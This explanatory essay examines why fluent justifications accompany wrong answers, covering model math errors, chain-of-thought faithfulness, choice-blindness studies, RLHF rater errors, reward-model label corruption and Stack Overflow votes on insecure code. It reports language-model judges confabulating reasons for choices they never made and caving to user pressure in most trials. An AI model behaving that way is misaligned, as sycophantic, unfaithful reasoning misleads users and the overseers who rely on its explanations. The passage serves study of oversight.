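# Fluent Justifications for Wrong Answers in Human and Model Explanations

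## What can be wrong with a convincing explanation?

A justification is the set of reasons given for an answer. Doctors, witnesses and scientists give justifications, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People rely on justifications most when they cannot check the answer itself. But a convincing justification can accompany a wrong answer, or a right answer that was reached in a different way from the one the justification describes.

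In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tested two leading models of the time, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, on ten questions from their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Martin Hairer's question was about the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution over random fields that comes from quantum field theory in three dimensions. He asked whether the same events still have probability zero after one adds the same smooth function to every field drawn from this distribution. They do not, but in some attempts a model answered that they do. It assumed that the Φ⁴₃ measure has the same probability-zero events as a simpler distribution, the free field, and reasoned correctly from there to the wrong answer. That assumption is false in three dimensions but true in two, so a reader who half-remembered the two-dimensional result could easily have missed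 the error.

People make the same kind of mistake. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines reviews of ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. One early review objected that a proof used the probability of success where it needed the probability of failure. The objection was reasonable for the formula the reviewer saw, and would even have supported a counterexample to it. But the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped an overbar, the line above a symbol that turns "success" into "failure", so the objection no longer held. The audit found no confirmed substantive error in any of the ten main results in the current reviews. The failures of February therefore still show what a well-argued wrong answer looks like, but they are a poor guide to how often the strongest models now go wrong in mathematics.

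### Right, sound and faithful

Whether an answer is right depends only on the question and the facts, not on its justification. A justification is *sound* if its premises are true and its steps support the answer. The argument about the Φ⁴₃ measure had good steps but was unsound because it had a false premise.

An unsound justification does not make the answer wrong. Mohammed Abouzaid's question in the same set was whether certain surfaces built from flat pieces can always be smoothed out. The models' best attempts correctly concluded that they can. One attempt relied on choosing regions around the edges that do not overlap the regions around the corners, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. Abouzaid judged that a mathematician could repair the proof with a good deal of extra calculation. Published human proofs have such flaws too. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes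 a system that translates proofs into a form a computer can check. In a peer-reviewed paper from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, the system found a lemma that is false as written and produced a counterexample. The theorem that relies on the lemma may well still be true.

In mathematics, a wrong answer cannot have a sound justification, because true premises and valid steps guarantee the conclusion. In other fields, the evidence usually supports a conclusion without proving it, so good reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer. For example, a doctor may correctly infer the most likely diagnosis from accurate test results, but the patient may turn out to have a rarer disease.

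A justification is *faithful* when it reports what produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warned that researchers often conflated the two. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, likewise require an explanation only to identify the factors that mattered to the outcome and describe correctly how they combined, not to list every internal computation.

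One common problem is that the explanation is a *post-hoc justification*, a set of reasons composed after the answer was settled. These reasons can still be good. A mathematician who guesses a theorem and proves it a year later has a sound proof, but the proof would be a false account of how the mathematician arrived at the guess, because it played no part in the guess.

The table shows the most important combinations, using calculations a reader can check. Three of the examples come from Barez and colleagues and use a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm, so its long side is 13 cm and its perimeter is 30 cm.

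| Answer | Justification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound and faithful | A pupil works out the long side by Pythagoras's theorem, adds the three sides to get 30 cm, and writes down exactly those steps. |
| Right | Sound, unfaithful | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 correctly. Asked how, it describes carrying the one, and leaves out the stored patterns for roughly similar sums that it also used. |
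| Right | Unsound, unfaithful | A model writes that the long side is 16 cm, then uses 13 cm without comment and arrives at the correct perimeter. |
| Wrong | Unsound, faithful | A pupil adds 36 and 59, forgets to carry the one, gets 85, and writes down exactly those steps. |
| Wrong | Unsound, unfaithful | Someone slips a false hint into the question, that the sides add up to 32 cm. A model copies the 32 into its last step and never mentions the hint. |

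The pupil who gets 85 is easy to help because the page shows where the sum went wrong. A teacher who reads the model's answer of 32 cm can see that the addition is wrong, but would blame the model's arithmetic when the hint caused the error.

Papers differ on whether a faithful explanation must also be sound. Barez and colleagues list soundness among the conditions for faithfulness, although they also grant that a model can reason incorrectly and report that reasoning accurately. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate the two, so a mistaken step can still be faithful. Their usage is more convenient because it gives us a name for cases like the pupil's honest 85. *GRACE* (2026), a set of test problems, uses "faithful" in another sense, for a step that stays true to the document supplied with the question, regardless of how the answer arose.

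The model's argument about the Φ⁴₃ measure was unsound, and its answer was wrong. The argument's faithfulness is unknown, because the text would read the same whether the false premise led the model to its answer or the model already had the answer and used the premise to fill a gap in the argument.

### How a language model comes to write reasons

A language model computes the next word, or piece of a word, from the text it is given. It adds that piece to the end and repeats the process with the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the text after *k* rounds, M is the model, and ⊕ means joining the new piece to the end. Only the text, and what the model could recompute from it, passes from one round to the next.

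A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer, either because the user asked for it or because its developers trained it to. It often improves the answer because the model can do only a limited amount of computing for each token (a word or piece of a word), and writing out the steps lets it build on earlier results.

Levy and colleagues use two examples to explain why one should hesitate to read this text as a record of the model's thinking. In the first, a person is in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and their memory goes blank every ten seconds. In each interval they can read the board and add one word. The board would fill up with whatever the person needed next, but it would leave out most of the mental work done within each interval, and it might use a private shorthand that a visitor would misread. The second example is the Catalan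 numbers, a sequence in which a formula yields each number from the ones before it. A program that computes 42 this way needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 first, but someone who saw only those numbers would not learn the formula.

A chain of thought can help a model produce an answer and still be a poor account of how the model reached it. Researchers disagree about how poor. Barez and colleagues discuss the opposing view that a model needs its written steps to solve hard problems, in which case the text is much closer to being the reasoning. Researchers test this by changing the question or the text and checking whether the answer changes.

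Reasoning can be post-hoc even when it comes before the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which a question can influence a model's answer, one through the chain of thought and one that bypasses it. When the influence takes the direct route, the answer is in effect already settled, and the chain is a post-hoc justification.

One stage of training, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), directly affects how convincing a model's text is. People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. Usually, a second program learns to predict those preferences, and training then adjusts the language model towards answers that this program scores highly. RLHF therefore rewards answers that raters approve of. If raters cannot tell a right answer from a well-argued wrong one, their marks contain no information about which is right.

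### Why overall accuracy misleads

An *overseer* is anyone who must decide whether to accept an answer, such as an RLHF rater, a juror, a journal reviewer or an ordinary user. The OpenAI staff who submitted an internal model's proofs for the *First Proof* questions were also overseers. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company at first thought its proof for the second question was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. In *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) described most of the submissions from outside the organising team as apparently "very convincing nonsense".

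An overseer's score can rise without the overseer getting any better at the job if the score is simply the number of correct judgements, meaning right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected.

Fluent explanations can increase the number of correct judgements a reader makes while also leading the reader to accept more wrong answers. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A reader who cannot tell them apart accepts 70% of each kind, accepting 56 right answers and rejecting 6 wrong ones, for 62 correct judgements. If a fluent explanation accompanies every answer and reassures the reader enough to accept 90% of each kind, the reader accepts 72 right answers and rejects 2 wrong ones, for 74 correct judgements. The number of wrong answers accepted also rises, from 14 to 18.

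Two other measures provide information that the total leaves out. *Wrong-answer acceptance*, also called the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that an overseer judges to be right. Here it rose from 70% to 90%. *Discrimination* is the ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Its simplest measure is the gap between the two acceptance rates, which was zero both before and after the explanations. The table also includes a more careful reader, who accepts 75% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

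| Reader | Right answers accepted, of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | Correct judgements, of 100 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 | 14 | 62 | 0 points |
| With fluent explanations | 72 | 18 | 74 | 0 points |
| Careful reader | 60 | 8 | 72 | 35 points |

The careful reader has lower overall accuracy than the reassured reader but accepts fewer than half as many wrong answers. The reassured reader's acceptance carries no information about whether an answer is right, because 72 of the 90 accepted answers are right, or 80%, the same share as in the full set. About 88% of the careful reader's 68 accepted answers are right.

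A formula shows the cause. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right and *a* the rate at which an undiscriminating reader accepts answers, whether right or wrong. The share of correct judgements is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*), which equals (1 − *p*) + *a*(2*p* − 1). When more than half the answers are right, this share grows with *a*, and a reader who accepts everything without looking scores 80 out of 100 in the example. When most answers are wrong, it falls as *a* grows. With 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones, the same rise in acceptance from 70% to 90% cuts correct judgements from 38 to 26.

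How much this matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. If rejecting a good answer wastes an hour and accepting a bad one harms a patient, it is wrong to maximise a total that counts the two errors equally.

### Two failures, two kinds of check

An overseer checks whether a justification is sound by examining its premises and steps. This takes knowledge, patience and sometimes a computer program that checks proofs, but not access to whoever produced the argument, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on its source. The overseer must examine the right text, as the missing overbar showed. A computer check covers only the statement that someone encoded, and as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a person must still confirm that it means the same as the published theorem.

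Even an expert cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Testing faithfulness requires changing something and seeing whether the answer changes with it, or looking inside the system. Even then, the evidence is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree from one task or model to another.

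What an overseer needs to check depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the perimeter of a triangle needs only the right answer and can ignore how it was produced. But a judge who consults a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend also needs to know how the program reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg use this case to show the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge assumes that the stated reasons are the program's actual reasons, and the explanation has legal consequences because of that assumption.

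An explanation can help users tell right answers from wrong ones without showing how the system reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would get better at spotting wrong answers, even though the highlights would not reveal how the system reached any of them.

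## Do people know why they gave the answer they gave?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a series of experiments on whether people's justifications match what actually influenced them. Most of the experiments changed one feature of a situation and then asked people what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements.

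In the most famous experiment, researchers posing as consumer researchers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

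Position was a *hidden cue*, something in a question or situation that sways the answer but that the justification doesn't mention. If the shoppers believed what they said, their explanations were *confabulations*, sincere but false accounts of one's own reasons.

People can remember a cue without realising that it influenced their answer. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. Across eight such questions, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Those reasons may well have been true, since about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway.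 The experiment therefore shows that the pairs influenced some students, but it can't identify which ones.

People also name influences that had no effect. In a test with 152 students, removing a description of a baby's messy crib from a passage of John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* made no detectable difference to its emotional impact. Of the students who had read the description, 86% said it had increased the impact.

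### Reporting a plausible cause

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause a response like theirs, rather than recalling their actual thinking. For example, someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have considered why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that the people they most dislike were not at this one.

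If this is right, outsiders who know only the outline of the situation should give the same explanations as the people in it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Participants read a job application that varied in five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or would later meet the participant. The participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Outsiders who never saw the application predicted the same effects. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

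| Quality rated | Participants' reports against actual effects | Participants' reports against outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants accurately reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but outsiders' predictions also had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. People generally know that good credentials suggest intelligence, so an accurate report is weak evidence that a person observed their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting a report as a sign of awareness only when it is more accurate than an outsider's prediction.

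They also acknowledged several weaknesses in their experiments. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish. A cue can also be one cause among several, so a person who names a different cause may be partly right. And nobody had asked the participants to pay attention to their thinking while they chose.

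### Explaining a choice one did not make

The stocking experiment cannot show that any particular shopper was wrong, because some people would have picked the rightmost pair wherever it lay. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be the real ones. They used a card trick:

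1. The experimenter shows the participant photographs of two women's faces, with a duplicate of the other face concealed behind each.
2. The participant points to the face they find more attractive.
3. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides over the hidden card, which shows the rejected face, while a sleeve covers the chosen one.
4. The participant picks up the card and explains the choice.

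Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped the faces in three of them. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Adding the swaps they mentioned in a later interview brought the total to no more than 26%. They missed swaps between very different faces about as often as swaps between similar ones. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

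Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between those and explanations of real choices. Some explanations given after a swap mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman they were shown instead. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. So some people still gave some of their real reasons, even though they had not objected to the swap.

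Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) reported a follow-up with 80 people in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. They used software to compare the words and meanings of 391 explanations, and again found very few differences between the reasons people gave for their real choices and for swapped ones, although the experimenter had encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute.

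A listener therefore cannot identify invented reasons by how they sound. This doesn't show that people also invent their reasons for ordinary choices. Someone who still has the photograph they chose may be remembering what they liked about it, and would naturally use the same words as someone inventing a reason.

### Three replies

A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment. It argues that they expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision, when it should reveal the deciding itself, and that they confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. A shopper could be fully aware of comparing the stockings and choosing the last pair without knowing that its position made it seem better. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does not make the shopper's explanation faithful,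 because a faithful answer to "why that pair?" has to include whatever tipped the choice.

The second reply concerns choice blindness, where researchers usually rely on participants to report the swaps they notice. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the task with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened after swaps even when people said nothing. The researchers later revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair. Participants identified 135 of the 206 swaps they had not reported, or about 66%, and the researchers concluded that they had noticed these at the time.

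In the first experiment, ten people never reported a swap. Nine of them said afterwards that they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along and given reasons for the picture in front of them. Their justifications were unfaithful but not confabulations, because these people knew they had chosen the other picture.

The 66% figure is uncertain. Participants later identified 83% of unreported swaps between colour photographs but only 29% of those between black-and-white faces, which are closer to the material of the 2005 experiment. The 29% figure may be too low, since people later identified only about half of the face swaps they had reported at the time. But participants may not have noticed some of the swaps they identified until the researchers revealed the trick. People in these computer versions also reported more than half of all swaps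 at the time, compared with 13% in the card trick, so the share who noticed but said nothing may differ too. The study gives reason to doubt that everyone who stays silent has missed the swap, but how many have missed it remains uncertain.

The third reply challenges Nisbett and Wilson most directly. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then rated how much each attribute had mattered and said whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as basing their choice on a single attribute. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices to estimate how much weight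 each person had actually given each attribute.

The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, which is easy to report. Without such people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% identified it fully correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

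In the other two studies, outsiders saw all of one person's choices and tried to work out the weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The people who had made the choices still did better, by 0.17 on average for homes and 0.25 for films. They passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, even though these outsiders were better informed than those of 1977. Morris and colleagues grant that the choosers may have drawn on private knowledge, such as memories of past choices, without observing their own thinking. The result still surprised decision scientists. When the researchers described the home study to 147 of them, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

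### When self-reports succeed and when they fail

These findings are compatible with the stocking experiment because the two studies examined different influences. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes in a table and told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and each attribute was a sensible reason for choosing a home or a film. Nisbett and Wilson themselves had expected people to report accurately when the real influence comes readily to mind, is a plausible cause of the response, and has few plausible alternatives.

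Nisbett and Wilson expected people to make errors about influences such as position, order, or comparison with an object seen just before, because these seem absurd as reasons for liking something. They also expected reports to get worse with time, as people forget what was in front of them. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes and shortcuts, and did not test whether people could report influences like position or order. Someone might know exactly how much they valued a large kitchen without knowing that they tend to favour the option on the right.

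People are also more likely to notice a swap when their preference is strong. Grassi and colleagues found that people reported more swaps when they had been confident in their choice, and they cite earlier work in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate.

An overseer can therefore trust a person's account of what they deliberately weighed more than their denial that anything else influenced them. Knowing which people to trust is harder. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate.

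### Raters who did not notice a swap

RLHF raters compare texts they have never seen and usually have no personal stake in, so they might be especially prone to choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 online workers. Each read 20 pairs of AI responses from a public set of preference data and chose the better response. For ten pairs, they also had to justify their choice on a page that showed only one response, under a heading that identified it as their choice. In four of these ten, the page showed the response they had rejected.

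Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant chose an answer explaining how people came to associate the planet Venus with Lucifer. The next page instead showed the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet. The participant's justification, which praised that answer as specific and accurate, was both unsound and unfaithful.

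Clear confabulation was much rarer than missed swaps. Only 42 of the 200 justifications drew on the substituted text. Another 69 fitted the response the participant had actually chosen, 71 were too vague to trace to either, and 18 pointed out the swap. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the trick in a final questionnaire, which fits Grassi and colleagues' finding that some people notice and keep quiet.

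The experiment casts doubt on using a rater's written reasons as evidence that the rating was well considered. The 91% does not estimate how many RLHF labels are wrong, because participants made their real choice before the swap, and an ordinary rating platform would have stored it correctly. Their preferences also seem to have been weak, since participants agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

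This is a small, single-author study, and some of its design choices could have affected the result. Professional platforms often keep both responses on screen, which would make a swap much easier to spot. Language models did the initial coding of the justifications, and the content categories were checked by hand.

### Models told that they chose the other answer

Developers can use language models as judges in place of human raters. Wu tested fifteen, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the response it had rejected, and asked it to explain why.

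Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one early trial, DeepSeek-V3 had preferred response B for steering the conversation towards practical steps and called response A unhelpful and repetitive. After the false statement, it praised A for answering the request directly and criticised B for going off on a tangent.

A model can catch the false statement only by checking it against the text of the conversation. Wu tested which part of the conversation mattered by having the models first reply with only the letter of their choice, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. It had apparently been recognising its choice by the reasons it had written, even though the letter alone was enough. Three other models also became significantly worse, one improved, and six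 remained almost perfect, so only some models depend on their earlier reasons.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. The message correctly named the model's choice but said the other response was much better and urged the model to reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across thirteen models (a coding error spoiled this condition for the other two). Models that could reliably tell which response they had chosen still abandoned it when a user disagreed.

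### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In RLHF, a *reward model* learns raters' preferences and uses them to score responses. When two scores differ by *d*, the model predicts that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring response with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). Wu trained two small reward models after randomly reversing a chosen share of the labels in their training data. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and when 32.6% were wrong for the larger.

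Accuracy, meaning how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher, barely showed the damage, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed. A simple case helps explain why. If raters prefer one response 80% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If 20% of the labels are then reversed at random, that response wins only 68% of the time, and the best-fitting gap falls to ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. The gap almost halves, but the same response still scores higher.

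Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. At 50% reversal, where the labels carry no information, the picks were no better than random. But the corrupted reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

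These errors were artificial, and Wu did not train a language model on the results. Real raters probably make more mistakes on close comparisons than on clear ones. In both reward models, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

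## Does approval from other readers show that an explanation is right?

In September 1990, Marilyn vos Savant used her column in the American magazine *Parade* to answer a reader's question about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, one hiding a car and the other two hiding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a door the contestant didn't pick to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the other closed door. Vos Savant said the contestant should switch. About 10,000 people wrote to her, nearly 1,000 of them with PhDs, and most said she was wrong. The puzzle became famous as the Monty Hall problem, after the host of a similar show.

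The critics usually argued that two doors remain and the car is behind one of them, so each has a probability of one half and switching makes no difference. This argument persuades people because most of it is true. The contestant can see no difference between the two doors, and people are used to treating two such options as equally likely, as with the sides of a coin.

Suppose the contestant picks door 1, and the host always opens a door with a goat and always offers the switch.

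| Car is behind | Host opens | Staying | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or door 3 | Wins | Loses |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | Loses | Wins |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | Loses | Wins |

The car is equally likely to be in each place, so staying wins one time in three and switching wins two times in three.

The critics ignored how the host chose which door to open. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, the host can open door 2 or door 3, and if he picks at random, he opens door 3 only half the time. So when he opens door 3, the car is twice as likely to be behind door 2 as behind door 1. The chances would be equal if the host had opened one of the two doors blindly and happened to reveal a goat. The critics' justification was sound for that game, much as the model's argument about the Φ⁴₃ measure would have worked in two dimensions.

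The letters were not a fair poll, because people who disagree with a column have more reason to write. But a fair poll could also have gone against vos Savant. Condorcet's jury theorem explains when a majority is reliable. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if a tempting argument cuts each person's chance to 40%, that falls to about 2%. In that case, asking more people makes the wrong answer look better supported.

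### Votes and reputation on a programming forum

Programming forums allow a larger test, because researchers can inspect the code in an answer and compare their judgment with the readers'. On Stack Overflow, the best-known of these forums, anyone can answer a question. The asker can mark one answer as accepted, and other users vote answers up or down. An answer's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes. Up-votes also earn the author reputation points, and the site calls users with at least 20,000 points "trusted users".

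Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, examined answers containing Java code for security tasks such as encrypting data. They used software to group near-identical code, then labelled the code by hand against a list of known security mistakes. This gave them 953 groups of security-related examples from 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

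Insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for secure answers, probably because a few insecure answers were very popular. A test that compares the ranking of scores, and so gives little weight to extreme values, found no significant difference (*p* = 0.97), so the averages do not show that voters generally preferred insecure code. The few popular insecure answers still matter because popular answers are the ones most people read.

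Acceptance and reputation are easier to assess because Chen and colleagues give the counts behind them. The table shows wrong-answer acceptance and discrimination calculated from those counts, with insecure answers treated as wrong.

| Sign of approval | Secure answers that had it | Insecure answers that had it | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the person who asked | 38% | 37% | 1 point |
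| Written by a trusted user | 17% | 11% | 6 points |

About 55% of accepted answers were secure, the same share as in the whole sample, so acceptance was almost no guide to security. Reputation was a slightly better guide, since 34% of the 208 answers by trusted users were insecure, compared with 47% of the answers by everyone else. Chen and colleagues conclude that reputation fails to identify trustworthy answers. That is fair advice for someone choosing a single answer, but their counts suggest that reputation carries some information. They suggest that people may have earned their points in areas other than security, and propose a separate score for each subject.

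The 45% share of insecure answers applies only to the sample, not to all security advice on the site. Code had to appear at least twice to be included, and the included answers had more views than those left out. The researchers also judged old answers by later knowledge. Some insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 used methods whose weaknesses, according to Chen and colleagues, came to light in 2011 and 2012, so the readers who approved of them may have had no reason to object.

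### Code that works on the example

Security is a specialist subject, so voters might do better on ordinary programming. In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?* (2018), Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues built a program called ExampleCheck to test this. It analyzed 380,000 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to derive rules for how programmers normally use 100 common Java functions. The researchers checked the rules by hand and kept 180. One rule requires a program to check that a list is long enough before fetching an item from it. ExampleCheck then looked for violations in 217,818 Stack Overflow posts and flagged 31% of them.

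Approval again made little difference. According to slides about the study (Pereira, 2018), ExampleCheck flagged 29% of posts that users had accepted or endorsed and 34% of the rest.

Two of the researchers examined 400 flagged posts and confirmed a real problem in 289, or 72%. If those posts were typical, ExampleCheck correctly flagged about 22% of all the posts, though it may have missed problems in others. Chuniversiteit, a blog that summarises software research, lists several causes of false alarms. Sometimes the code followed a correct but unusual pattern, or the answer was split across several blocks of code. In other cases, the necessary warning was in the surrounding text, which ExampleCheck did not read.

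One accepted answer shows how faulty code can win approval. It explains how to read a value from a message in JSON, a common format for exchanging data. Reinhardt, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Augmenting Stack Overflow with API Usage Patterns Mined from GitHub*, point out that the program crashes if the value is missing, but a reader who tries the code on a complete message will see it work. They found that many unreliable examples were simplified in this way to run on data prepared for the illustration, so an answer can teach the main idea well and still be unsafe to copy.

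### An insecure answer with a sensible reason

The most common security mistake in Chen and colleagues' sample involved encrypted connections, and about 70% of the answers on this subject were insecure. *Secure Coding Practices in Java* (Meng, Nagy and colleagues, 2017) describes how such answers arise.

A developer's program must connect to a server but stops because it cannot find a valid certificate. A certificate links a server's name to its encryption key, and a company that the program already trusts normally vouches for it. Before connecting, the program checks that it trusts whoever issued the certificate and that the name matches the server. The suggested answer replaces the first check with an empty one that accepts every certificate, so the error disappears and the program connects.

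A summary of *Secure Coding Practices in Java* quotes a developer who wanted a program to accept any certificate "because I'm only ever pointing to one server". This sounds sensible because the developer chose the only address the program will ever contact, whereas a web browser has to check the identity of thousands of unfamiliar sites.

The reason is unsound because an address does not prove who is replying. Someone who controls the Wi-Fi network can intercept the connection and present their own certificate, which the program will accept. The attacker can then read or change every message before passing it on to the real server, without the developer noticing. Having only one server is a reason to choose a safer solution, because the developer can tell the program to trust only that server's certificate.

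Other developers said they needed the code only for debugging and would never use it in a finished product. Meng and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such code often ends up in finished products. Chen and colleagues mention a study that found insecure code from Stack Overflow in 196,403 Android apps.

Readers rarely added the missing warning. The largest group of insecure examples that Chen and colleagues found contained 32 near-copies of code for this task, and users had accepted 13 of them. One answer included a warning against using the code in a finished product, six had at least one comment about the weakness, and the other 25 had no sign of a problem.

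### What votes measure

A vote usually comes from someone who wanted an error to go away, and insecure code often achieves that. Meng and colleagues describe a case in which protection against forged requests was blocking a developer's program. In a forged request, a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send an instruction, such as a bank transfer, to a site where the visitor is logged in. Someone advised switching the protection off. The developer accepted the answer, reported that it had solved the problem, and added, "I have no idea why it was enabled by default". The report that the program now ran was honest and accurate, but readers who saw the mark of acceptance could easily have taken it as a judgement that the advice was good.

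Approval also depends on how a page presents the answers. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, analysed 23 million votes from 250 communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. In their models, the best predictors of which answer people chose were its position on the page and its share of all the words in the answers. The answerer's reputation, the answer's readability and its links to other sources mattered little.

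The site lists answers by score, so an answer that gains a few early votes moves up, more people see it first, and it gains further votes. Acceptance has a similar effect. Burghardt and colleagues found that people were more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, particularly when there were many answers. Acceptance presumably did not change the answer's quality. Later votes therefore partly repeat earlier judgements, and the jury theorem does not apply to them.

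The people who asked the questions relied even more than voters did on an answer's position and length. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that askers are less able to recognise a correct answer. An asker's acceptance of an answer is therefore a poor substitute for expert assessment, although researchers had often used it as one.

These results come from observing votes, without an experiment that changed the order of answers. Answers may rise to the top because they are good, and longer answers may contain more useful information. Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these effects from readers' shortcuts. Their strongest evidence for shortcuts is that position and length predicted choices better as the number of answers grew, as one would expect if people were coping with too much to read. This pattern could also arise if people who vote later are less careful.

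Older answers have also had more time to collect votes, and they keep those votes when their advice goes out of date. In 2011, someone accepted an answer recommending DES, a weak encryption method. Commenters later pointed out the weakness, and a secure answer appeared in 2013, after the first had already had two years to collect votes. Readers do not reliably report such problems. Reinhardt and colleagues cite a study of 200 accepted posts in which 86 used outdated functions, but other users had reported only 3 of the 86.

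### Newer data

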